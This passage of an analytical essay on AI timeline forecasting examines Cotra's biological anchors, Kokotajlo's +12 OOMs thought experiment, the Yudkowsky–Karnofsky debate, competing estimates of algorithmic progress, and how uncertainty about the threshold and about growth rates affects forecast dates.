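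Cotra's six hypotheses use more specific evidence. To test how much they add to the range alone, we can replace her mixture with a log-uniform distribution between her lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP and her evolution figure of 1e41, keeping her 10% probability that the requirement is higher still. This crude substitute has a median of about 3e33 FLOP. Her median is between 3e34 and 1e35, one to one and a half OOMs higher, which amounts to three or four years at 0.36 OOMs a year. The median date therefore depends mostly on the two endpoints and only a little on the four hypotheses between them.

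In the lower part of the distribution, however, the mixture contains information that affects the forecast for the next decade. The substitute puts 21% of its probability below 1e28 FLOP. In Cotra's mixture, only the lifetime hypothesis has its median that low, and she gave it a weight of 5% because models need far more examples than children do.

However, the three neural-network hypotheses use the same estimate of the brain's computation, so an error in it would move all three in the same direction. The spread between the hypotheses doesn't measure this shared error. Adding another hypothesis based on the same estimate would make the analysis look more thorough without providing any independent evidence.

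The weights vary in how much evidence they reflect. Cotra's split between short, medium and long horizons depends on how well skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones, which researchers could measure. It is harder to think of an observation that would show whether evolution should get 5% or 20% of the weight. Davidson says he set the weights on his own versions "using intuition". Such a number is still informative, as any well-informed person's opinion is, but the calculation that follows doesn't make it more reliable.

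### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose later forecasts used time horizons, tried to estimate the distribution without using the brain as a reference point. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) asks the reader to imagine that a "Compute Fairy" makes all computers a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. AI projects that actually used 1e23 FLOP could then use 1e35, and an ordinary academic experiment would get 1e32. The reader is asked what people could build by the end of 2020 and how likely it is that some of it would be transformative.

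The second answer is an estimate of F at 1e35 FLOP, with 2020 algorithms and a few years to experiment, so it can go straight into Cotra's model. To help readers answer, he sketched five projects:

| Project | How it would use the compute |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a version of AlphaStar as large as a human brain on some 30,000 video games, as well as text, images and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a language model with 1e17 parameters, build 50,000 agents that each make 100 million calls to it to divide up tasks and carry them out, and evolve the best of them |
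| Crystal Nights | Evolve intelligent creatures in a simulated world, using a million times less compute than Cotra's evolution estimate |
| Skunkworks | Design machines automatically by testing a thousand variations over a thousand generations in very detailed simulations |
| Neuromorph | Simulate a scanned brain neuron by neuron and adjust the simulation over 100,000 generations until it learns |

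Kokotajlo put the probability of transformative AI at 90%. His own reasoning suggested 99%, but he lowered it to allow for things he hadn't thought of and for people who disagreed. Cotra's median of roughly 1e35 FLOP amounts to a probability of 50% on the same question.

He calculated that a more moderate answer of 80% would move her median from about 2050 to about 2040. Multiplying all her probabilities below 1e35 by 1.6 would turn 30% into 48%, and her model reached 30% shortly after 2040. He considered this a low estimate because the new distribution would fall off abruptly at 1e35, and a smoother one would have more probability at lower levels.

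The question has an advantage over Cotra's because starting with the compute makes it easier to see alternative ways to get the same result. Someone who starts with one imagined technology and asks how much compute it needs may overlook a way that needs less.

But the five projects may be less independent than they look. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 97%. Kokotajlo later pointed out that they could fail together. He gave a 20% chance that the scaling laws for language models would level off within about six orders of magnitude, and thought that Amp(GPT-7) would then probably fail and OmegaStar might too.

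In the comments, Rohin Shah, later first author on Google DeepMind's safety strategy, pressed Kokotajlo on Neuromorph. A nematode worm has only 302 neurons, and simulating 100 generations of 100 worms, with each worm run for a simulated day, would take about 3e17 FLOP, or $3. Yet as far as Shah knew, nobody had produced a working simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms are probably harder to simulate per neuron than people, because a worm's genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah answered that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost only to $300. He thought the project's description probably left out so many details, such as how the neurons connect, that searching through the possibilities would use up the budget.

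That is a strong objection to Neuromorph, which Kokotajlo already considered the least likely of the five to succeed, though still more likely than not. The objection matters less for the language model, which developers could build in much the same way as existing ones. It is harder to know what such a model could do, and we can't infer that from the size of its training run. Everyone who answered Kokotajlo's online poll agreed with him, but he later met several people who gave a probability below 80%. The poll is weak evidence about informed opinion because its respondents chose to read and answer the post.

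A single answer also leaves most of the distribution undetermined. Suppose a forecaster accepts a 90% probability that the threshold is at or below 1e35 FLOP. If she spreads that probability evenly over the 11 OOMs from 1e24, her median is about 1e30. If she thinks only the largest of these projects would work, her median may be close to 1e35, which would be reached 14 years later at 0.36 OOMs a year. Asking the same question for three, six and nine additional OOMs would constrain the shape much more, and the smaller amounts are easier to imagine.

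### Can the brain say anything about a different design?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, uses an imagined conversation with Moravec in 1988 to argue that the brain comparison is the wrong place to start. He says the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of AI improves, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the first. The second is much harder to quantify, and about the third, Yudkowsky wrote, "we know almost nothing". He thought that not knowing any one of the three was enough to ruin the forecast.

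He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would be destroyed, because nobody knows what IQ is needed now. A forecaster who knows the input trend precisely but has no idea of the threshold has the same problem.

Yudkowsky also denied that the brain's computation is a minimum, because he was confident that a good enough designer could build a mind with less. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about 100 steps in a row on a quick perceptual task and has to do an enormous number of things in parallel. A computer can do billions of steps one after another. Fast serial hardware can imitate slow parallel hardware, but the reverse isn't generally true.

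Yudkowsky did not accept it as a maximum either. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) quotes him doubting that the methods of the time would produce human-level intelligence at all. He mostly suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size Cotra proposed, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. The first successful design might not even have the properties her model estimates, such as being a single network with a certain number of parameters. He also found it suspicious that her median was 30 years away. Platt's law is a saying that forecasters always put strong AI about 30 years away, and he suspected that a model with so many adjustable inputs had just reproduced that number.

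Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism attacks a claim Cotra never made. She estimated when one particular route to transformative AI would become affordable, and didn't assume that developers would get there through the deep learning of 2020. By the time that route is affordable, somebody may have taken it or found a cheaper one. On this reading, her estimate is a soft upper bound on the requirement, even if a different design succeeds first.

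He also denied that the report leads everyone to 30 years. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had studied it and arrived at 15 or less. So the model doesn't commit its users to a particular date, but much of the answer comes from their own assumptions, since people who read the same report can differ by 25 years.

Yudkowsky conceded that someone who has looked for a more precise model and failed to find one should put a probability distribution on the uncertainty. But he insisted that this distribution would describe that person's ignorance, and that someone who knows more may have a narrower one without being overconfident. That is correct, but it doesn't show who knows more. He gave few numbers, although Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) mentions that he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan, not entirely seriously, even odds on 2030.

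In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky acknowledges most of the weaknesses that critics have pointed out. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he accepts that developers may well be using dramatically new methods by the time they reach transformative AI. He also says that someone who expects transformative AI soon for other reasons shouldn't change their mind because of the biological anchors report. His case against early dates was mostly that nobody had given strong arguments for them and that the burden of proof lay with those who expected them.

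Yudkowsky and Karnofsky still disagreed about whether something close to existing methods would work with enough compute. Yudkowsky called this "tentative" and "probably false", while Karnofsky thought it "tentative and probably true". Models descended from GPT have since gone well beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky's view. But developers also added large amounts of reinforcement learning, so this progress doesn't show how far the methods of 2021 would have gone unchanged.

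### What a bound requires

Karnofsky's argument can be put precisely. Let T₁ be the compute that the known route requires, and let T be the threshold, which is the lowest requirement of any route available. T can't be higher than T₁, so for every level of compute x,

P(T ≤ x) ≥ P(T₁ ≤ x).

Yudkowsky's point that another design may need a completely different amount of compute doesn't affect this inequality. If the other design needs more, developers can use the known route, and if it needs less, the threshold is lower. His doubt that the known route works at all matters much more, because it makes the right-hand side small. Someone who gives that route only a 10% chance of working by 1e35 FLOP can conclude only that the threshold has at least a 10% chance of being at or below 1e35 FLOP, which rules out very little.

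A bound of this kind needs only one point of the distribution. In the simplified version of Cotra's trend, effective compute reaches 1e35 FLOP around 2047. Someone who thinks the known route has a 50% chance of working at that level can conclude that the capability has at least a 50% chance of being attainable by 2047. With Kokotajlo's answer, the chance is at least 90%. Neither has to specify how the probability is spread below 1e35 FLOP, or how high the requirement is if 1e35 FLOP isn't enough.

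But the bound doesn't show how much earlier the threshold might be, so it is compatible with almost any probability of reaching the threshold by 2030. Cotra's 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, which Alexander reports, also depends on how much probability she gave to the lowest compute requirements. Someone who trusts the report only as an upper bound can't use it to estimate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years.

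On balance, Cotra treated her model's output as a rough central estimate, not simply as a bound. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, she says that unknown routes needing less compute should make her probabilities too low, but that other considerations push the other way. She expected the model to overestimate the chances in the very short term and to underestimate them late in the century, when someone would probably have found another route. Her overall judgement may be sensible, but she gave no numbers for these adjustments, so nobody can check their size. Epoch AI's factor of 5/7 in the Direct Approach was no better supported, but critics could vary it and see how the dates changed.

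## Is effective compute a single quantity on which a threshold can lie?

Forecasters express the threshold as a distribution over effective compute, a scale that treats ten times as much hardware and ten times more efficient algorithms as the same amount of progress. If the two are not interchangeable, systems that reach the same level of effective compute by different routes may differ in whether they have the capability. There would then be no single threshold for the distribution to describe.

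### Converting algorithms into compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, starts from a line showing how capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. Better software, which here includes training data as well as algorithms, moves the line to the left, so developers need less compute for the same capability. If they needed 1e25 FLOP last year and need 2e24 now, software has become five times as efficient. A single multiplier describes the gain at every capability level only if the old and new lines are parallel.

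Developers rarely train two models of exactly the same capability, so researchers have to estimate the shift. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. It then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, where each family shares the same data and algorithms, to isolate the effect of compute. On average, ten times as much compute raised the score by 0.39. Among the most capable models, the score at a given amount of compute rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the yearly rise by the effect of compute gives 0.77 OOMs a year, so software became about six times as efficient each year.

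The estimate depends heavily on the 0.39 figure, which comes from only twelve models. In the Llama 3.1 family, ten times as much compute raised the score by just 0.28. At that rate, the same software improvement is equivalent to more orders of magnitude of compute, and the estimate rises to about 20 times a year. Using the Llama 2 family instead gives 4 times a year. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

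### From 1.6 to 60 times a year

The commonly cited figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), also led by Ho. The paper takes the scaling law behind the Direct Approach and multiplies model size and the amount of training data by factors that grow exponentially with time. Its dataset covers language models from 2012 to 2023.

Two later estimates differ widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of the designs and datasets published in each year from 2019 to 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead tracks the smallest training run that has reached each of several capability levels.

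| Source | What it compares | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models with the designs and data of 2019 and 2025 | 1.6× | 1.5 to 1.65× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Error in predicting text | 3× | 1.5 to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6× | 1 to 50× |
| Scher | Smallest run that matches an existing capability | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) | 2 to 30,000×, depending on the level |

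The ranges aren't comparable because Patel and Han's narrow one reflects only the noise in their own experiment, while Scher's shows how much his result varies across capability levels.

These differences affect when a threshold is reached. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs. If that continues, a threshold 6 OOMs away takes almost nine years to reach with no improvement in software, about five if software improves threefold a year, four at sixfold and two and a half at fiftyfold.

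Including the training that follows pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), Ho's own best guess is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He admits that this guess might change from day to day.

### Leading and catching up

Scher measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Forecasters predicting when a new capability will first appear need the rate at the frontier, and there are good reasons to expect catching up to be faster. Followers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But as Epoch AI points out, distillation doesn't let the same amount of compute reach a capability that no model has had before. A forecaster who used Scher's 60 times a year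 in c(t) would therefore predict dates that are much too early.

A commenter objected that Scher's result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The objection was mostly wrong. When Scher removed both models, the average was 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. As a check, he also compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. However, it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens before it answers, so some of the compute saved in training is used at inference instead.

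### Efficient at what?

Patel and Han found that better data had raised efficiency 12-fold over the whole period, and better model designs only 3.7-fold. Better data improves some skills much more than others. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), suggests that Llama 2, which learned mostly from random web pages, probably knows far more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3, which was trained on synthetic math, code and multiple-choice questions. Such knowledge has little practical use, but the example shows that Qwen3's advantage over Llama 2 depends on the skill being measured, so a single number can't describe it.

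The same problem appears on tests that people do care about. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Progress shared by all developers multiplied efficiency by 7.5 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 11 on difficult math problems.

Multiplying the gains of successive years can therefore mislead. If new data make models ten times as efficient at math one year and ten times as efficient at coding the next, models have not become a hundred times as efficient at either. For a capability threshold, forecasters need the multiplier for that capability. They can measure it for benchmark questions, but they have little reason to expect the same multiplier for, say, running a research project for a year, where good training data are much scarcer.

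### Gains that grow with scale

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that, in computer vision, the measured gain from newer methods depends on how hard the chosen target is. Old methods can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so newer methods look only slightly better. On a hard target, the old methods may need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with language models. They trained Transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of error and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the lines relating error to compute for the two designs are not parallel.

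Suppose the removable part of the error falls in proportion to C^(−a) under the old design and C^(−b) under the new one, where C is training compute. The new design's multiplier is proportional to C^(1 − a/b), with C measured in the old design's compute. If a and b are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the new design's advantage keeps growing as developers train bigger models, even if nobody invents anything else.

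Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3e22 FLOP, which the trend among notable models had reached by 2023, though the largest runs already used far more. They estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, compared with 22,000-fold in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed another 3.7. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The many smaller inventions added little, and they overlapped. At small scale, multiplying the separately measured gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the combination delivered only 7.9-fold.

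Even the rate of progress depends on which architecture is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers, a growth rate of zero.

If every model's performance were a single number, changing the reference algorithm would keep the models in the same order but change the number of OOMs between them. A threshold could be 6 OOMs away in one set of units and 9 in another. Forecasters can use either set as long as they measure the threshold and the trend against the same algorithm. But they go wrong if they also assume that the software trend continues independently of hardware. For example, if the multiplier doubles whenever compute grows tenfold, compute growth of 0.7 OOMs a year produces another 0.2 OOMs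 a year of apparent software progress, which stops if compute stops growing.

The evidence for such a strong dependence on scale is weak. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and Ho calls the extrapolation over five orders of magnitude of compute heroic. Large LSTMs might also have performed better with more careful tuning. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently rose for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more naturally than scale dependence.

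### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the computation after pretraining

OpenAI's GPT-5 is clearly more capable than GPT-4.5, which came out about half a year earlier, but it probably used less training compute. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65. At 0.39 per OOM, the difference corresponds to about 1.4 OOMs of effective compute. If GPT-5 did use less training compute, its software must have been at least 28 times as efficient as GPT-4.5's on this scale.

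Much of the difference probably comes from reinforcement learning and from letting the model reason at length before it answers. Ho and a colleague separately estimate that the step to the first reasoning models improved results on science and math benchmarks as much as roughly ten times the pretraining compute would have. Researchers can't say much about the general trend, because developers publish very little about how much compute they use after pretraining. Comparing individual models gives implausible results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute, which implies a rate of improvement of more than 200 million times a year.

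The AI Futures Model treats the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, or 4 OOMs. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, and the same conversion as before gives an increase of only about 500-fold, or 2.7 OOMs. That figure ranges from 200 to 6,000 depending on which Llama family is used to estimate the slope. A threshold 6 OOMs above GPT-5 is therefore 1.5 GPT-4-to-GPT-5 steps away on the first scale and 2.2 on the second. GPT-5 came about 2.4 years after GPT-4, so at the same pace it would take 3.6 years to reach the threshold on the first scale and 5.3 on the second. The brain-based thresholds in Cotra's and Davidson's models use a third unit, FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and nobody has shown how to convert it into either of the others.

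Inference makes the conversion harder, because there seems to be no fixed rate at which inference compute can replace training compute. In a comparison by one of the AI Futures forecasters, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, levels off at tasks that take people about ten minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 gets past two hours. GPT-5 may therefore save no compute on ten-minute tasks, but no practical amount of extra inference would let GPT-4o match it on two-hour tasks. A rule such as GATE's, in which two OOMs of inference compute replace one OOM of training compute, is at best an average over tasks of different difficulty.

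It is also unclear which training compute to count. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 depended on the larger GPT-4.5 in a similar way, the compute needed to produce it would include GPT-4.5's training compute as well as that of its own final run.

Developers also cannot repeat all of these gains. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the current rate for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. A forecaster who counts the step to GPT-5 as 4 OOMs and extrapolates that pace is assuming that another source of gains will replace this scaling.

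### More copies or better ones

In models where AI speeds up research, a single scale also has to cover both efficiency and capability. More efficient software lets a developer run more copies of a system, while a more capable system can do tasks that the old one could not. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that neither can replace the other. If more copies could make up for lower capability, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

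In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that all have to be done, and AI can do a share α of them. However many copies run, output can't exceed the output of the human researchers alone by more than a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold. More efficiency brings output closer to this ceiling but doesn't lift it.

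Two companies with the same effective compute could thus differ greatly in how close they are to automating research, if one has a more capable model and the other can run more copies. Davidson's model partly accounts for this by separating the compute needed to train a system from the compute needed to run it. But it uses one measure of software quality for both, so it cannot represent software improvements that reduce the compute needed to run a system without making it more capable.

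### Predicting performance from performance

Nobody measures software efficiency directly. All the estimates above are inferred from how well models perform, which could make the argument circular. When GPT-5 does better than its training compute would suggest, the analyst attributes the difference to software and raises the model's effective compute by just enough to explain the result. No model's performance could then count as evidence against the claim that capability rises with effective compute.

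The scale is informative if it predicts data that were not used to construct it. Ho and colleagues tested this with models whose time horizons METR had measured. They fitted a line from capability score to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The capability scores explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. This is decent evidence that the scores capture something general, although METR's tasks and the benchmarks are both weighted towards the kind of work that developers train for.

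Predicting future scores worked less well. A straight line through the scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated those of the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. Over a longer period, Ho and colleagues found that the scores rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards, an acceleration that the earlier scores had given no sign of.

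Scales built from performance generally have this weakness. They can be used to measure how far AI has come and, if the past pace continues, to predict when it will have come as far again. But they can't be used to predict how the pace will change when spending slows or good data run out, and making that prediction was the reason for using inputs in the first place.

### One design, different thresholds

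Even if everyone agreed on the units, a design might not have a definite threshold. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not.

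Performance jumped at a particular size with some random seeds and improved gradually with others. The most common result also jumped, but the share of models that succeeded rose fairly smoothly. Some three-layer models could do the task, well below the size at which most seeds succeeded. Someone who trained one model of each size would have put the threshold too high, or at least at a size that depended on the seed.

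Zhao and colleagues then made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer of each. They continued training the copies on a mixture that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies ended up near 0% on a test of such questions because they never learned to answer in the right format. The others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All 80 copies of a model three times as large reached about that level. The split among the smaller copies remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error, so right-or-wrong scoring did not cause it.

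A follow-up, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), used models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each size. It found that a skill can appear suddenly during training, when the model learns which earlier words to attend to.

For forecasting, the threshold of one design is then better described by a curve p(x), the chance that a training run with effective compute x succeeds. If p is 20%, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is 67%. Success may therefore be possible well below the level at which a developer can count on it. The higher level matters more at the frontier, where runs are very expensive, though separate attempts by several companies lower it.

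These results come from tiny models and narrow skills, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times to see how much luck matters there. A broad capability that draws on thousands of skills may vary less, because good and bad luck average out, or more, if it fails whenever one crucial skill is missing. Mertens and colleagues give a rough idea of the variation among real models. After adjusting for compute, release date and developer, they found that models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. This 1.6-OOM difference reflects deliberate choices such as specialization as well as luck. It matters little in a threshold distribution that spans more than ten OOMs, but it is large in a forecast for the next two or three years.

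### How good a rough scale has to be

Most forecasters who use effective compute know that it is a simplification, but it has worked tolerably well. Ho and colleagues give each model a single general score, which predicts its results well on most benchmarks with enough data. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models better at coding and worse at interpreting images than their general score implies, but these differences are modest compared with the progress of all the leading models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold between the best model at the start of their data and the best at the end. When one measurable input matters this much, the scale can still be useful despite considerable error in the others.

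However, those data end when GPT-4.5 was the best model. The close link between training compute and frontier performance therefore predates GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. This makes the link weakest as evidence for the scale in the current period, which matters most to forecasters.

Two kinds of evidence could show that effective compute is not a single scale on which a threshold can be located. The first could come from repeating Gundlach and colleagues' experiment with current designs, current data and far more compute. If the advantage of new methods kept growing severalfold with every few OOMs, a threshold estimate could not rely on a fixed multiplier across the ten or more OOMs that the distributions cover. The second would be a systematic difference between models that reach the same score by different routes. In Ho and colleagues' list, for example,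 GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, scores 2.09, and o1-mini, a small model with it, scores 2.16. If pairs like this did about equally well on long, unfamiliar work that no benchmark covers, a forecaster could reasonably keep treating the routes as interchangeable. If one kind of model consistently failed at such work, the threshold for that work would depend on the route, and a forecaster would need a separate distribution for each.

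## How much precision does a smooth input trend add when the threshold is very uncertain?

Even if forecasters agreed on how to measure effective compute, they would still have to estimate how fast it will grow and how many OOMs separate today's systems from the threshold. Researchers have worked hard on the growth rate because they can measure it, at least roughly. But if the threshold may lie almost anywhere across many OOMs, even knowing the growth rate perfectly does little to narrow the forecast of when systems will reach it.

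### Two sources of error

Suppose the threshold lies Δ OOMs above today's largest training run, with a standard deviation of s OOMs, and effective compute grows by g OOMs a year, with a standard deviation of u. The central estimate of the wait is Δ/g years. An error of one OOM in the distance changes the wait by 1/g years. A small error in the growth rate changes it by about Δ/g² times the error, because a different pace adds or saves a little time on every OOM along the way. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

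variance of the date ≈ (s/g)² + (Δu/g²)².

Suppose a threshold is 6 OOMs away with a standard deviation of 3, and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year with a standard deviation of 0.2. The distance and growth rate are close to the middle values in Kwa's model, while the spread of 3 OOMs is wider than his and much narrower than the Direct Approach's. The uncertain threshold contributes 3.0 years to the standard deviation of the date, and the uncertain trend contributes 1.2. Together they give 3.2 years, because their squares add. Learning the growth rate exactly would reduce this to 3.0 years, a gain of less than three months.

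Narrowing the threshold's standard deviation from 3 OOMs to 2 would help about four times as much, even if the trend stayed just as uncertain. The table shows how the value of a better trend depends on what the forecaster knows about the threshold.

| Standard deviation of the threshold | Standard deviation of the date | The same, if the trend were known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOMs | 1.3 years | 0.5 years |
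| 1 OOM | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 2 OOMs | 2.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 OOMs | 3.2 years | 3.0 years |

Dividing the formula by the square of the central wait reduces the comparison to two percentage errors, s/Δ for the threshold and u/g for the trend. In the example, the distance is uncertain by 50% and the growth rate by 20%. They would contribute equally if the distance were also uncertain by 20%, or 1.2 OOMs.

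In this formula, u is the uncertainty about the average growth rate over the whole wait. Year-to-year fluctuations matter much less because they tend to cancel. If growth varied independently by 0.2 OOMs each year around a known average, the six-year average would vary by only about 0.08, which would move the date by half a year.

A standard deviation of 0.2 for the trend may be too small, because estimates of software progress alone range from 1.6× to 60× per year. But doubling it to 0.4 raises the total uncertainty only to 3.8 years, and perfect knowledge of the trend would still leave 3.0 years.

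### When knowing the trend helps more

Measuring the trend more precisely adds little in this example because growth is fast. Suppose effective compute grows by only 0.4 OOMs a year, and the standard deviation of that rate is still 0.2. The threshold and the trend then contribute 7.5 years of uncertainty each, which combine to 10.6 years, and learning the trend exactly would remove about three. The trend matters more here because an error of 0.2 is half of the slower growth rate, compared with a fifth of the faster one.

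The formula is also less accurate when growth is slow, because it treats errors in both directions alike. At the central growth rate of 0.4 OOMs a year, the wait for 6 OOMs is 15 years. Growth of 0.6 OOMs a year shortens the wait by five years, to 10, while growth of 0.2 lengthens it by 15 years, to 30. When growth may be this slow, a forecaster should simulate the dates instead of using the formula.

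The assumption that the threshold and the input trend are independent may also fail. In the Open Philanthropy summary of his takeoff report, Davidson describes a medium correlation between the training requirement and the growth of investment. If the requirement is low, companies start the run-up to AGI at lower spending and can increase it more quickly. Growth would then tend to be slower when the threshold is higher, which would make late arrival dates later and early ones earlier.

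With a correlation of 0.5 in this direction, the standard deviation in the first example rises from 3.2 to about 3.7 years. Learning the growth rate exactly would reduce it to 2.6 years, because the growth rate would also be evidence about the threshold. But the relevant growth rate is the one after investors have recognised the value of AI, so measuring today's growth more carefully would reveal much less.

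### A wrong trend moves the whole forecast

Forecasters still need a roughly correct growth rate, even though measuring it more precisely adds little. If effective compute grows by 0.4 OOMs a year instead of the expected 1, the central date in the example moves from 6 to 15 years away. That nine-year shift is three times the original standard deviation.

An error in the assumed growth rate can change the probability of reaching the threshold by a fixed date much more than modest uncertainty about that rate does. Suppose the threshold follows a normal distribution centred 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above today's effective compute, with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. If effective compute grows by exactly 1 OOM a year, the chance of reaching the threshold within ten years is 91%. If the growth rate still averages 1 OOM a year but has a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance is 87%. If growth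 is only 0.4 OOMs a year, the chance is 25%.

The reason is that an honest estimate of u already allows for both fast and slow growth, whose effects on the probability partly cancel. If growth falls far outside the range the forecaster allowed for, its effect isn't offset in this way. Setting u too small therefore barely changes the calculated width of the forecast, but the forecast may be centred on the wrong decade.

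For example, most of the measurements Davidson found for particular fields of AI suggested that algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years. He assumed 2.5 years, as Cotra had done, because he expected slower progress on the kind of training that AGI requires. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates of compute-based models have more recently moved from around 2040 to around 2030 after updates for faster growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency.

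A forecaster with a wide threshold distribution needs a roughly correct growth rate. Once the percentage error in that rate is well below the percentage uncertainty about the distance to the threshold, refining the rate further barely narrows the forecast.

### What a slowdown does to the later years

The speed of the trend also determines how the threshold distribution is spread over time. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie in each of the next 15 OOMs, so each OOM has a probability of 6.7%. The chance of reaching the threshold in the first year is then 6.7% if effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, and 2% if it grows by 0.3 OOMs a year.

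Developers may maintain fast growth for a few years and then run short of money, chips or electricity. The table compares steady growth of 1 OOM a year with growth that falls to 0.3 after four years.

| Chance that the threshold has been reached | OOMs of growth needed | Years at a steady 1 OOM a year | Years if growth falls to 0.3 after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
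| 50% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| 75% | 11.3 | 11.3 | 28 |
| 90% | 13.5 | 13.5 | 36 |

The slowdown doesn't affect the early part of the forecast, but it delays the median by eight years and the 90% point by 22. After the fourth year, every OOM takes 3.3 years instead of one, so each OOM between the start of the slowdown and the threshold adds 2.3 years of delay. The time between the 10% and 90% points grows from 12 years to 34, even though the threshold distribution is the same and the forecaster knows both growth paths exactly.

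Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is physical training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers improve their algorithms by running experiments, so A grows according to

A′ ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much research gains from more of it, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. A slowdown in compute then slows the growth of A as well as that of C.

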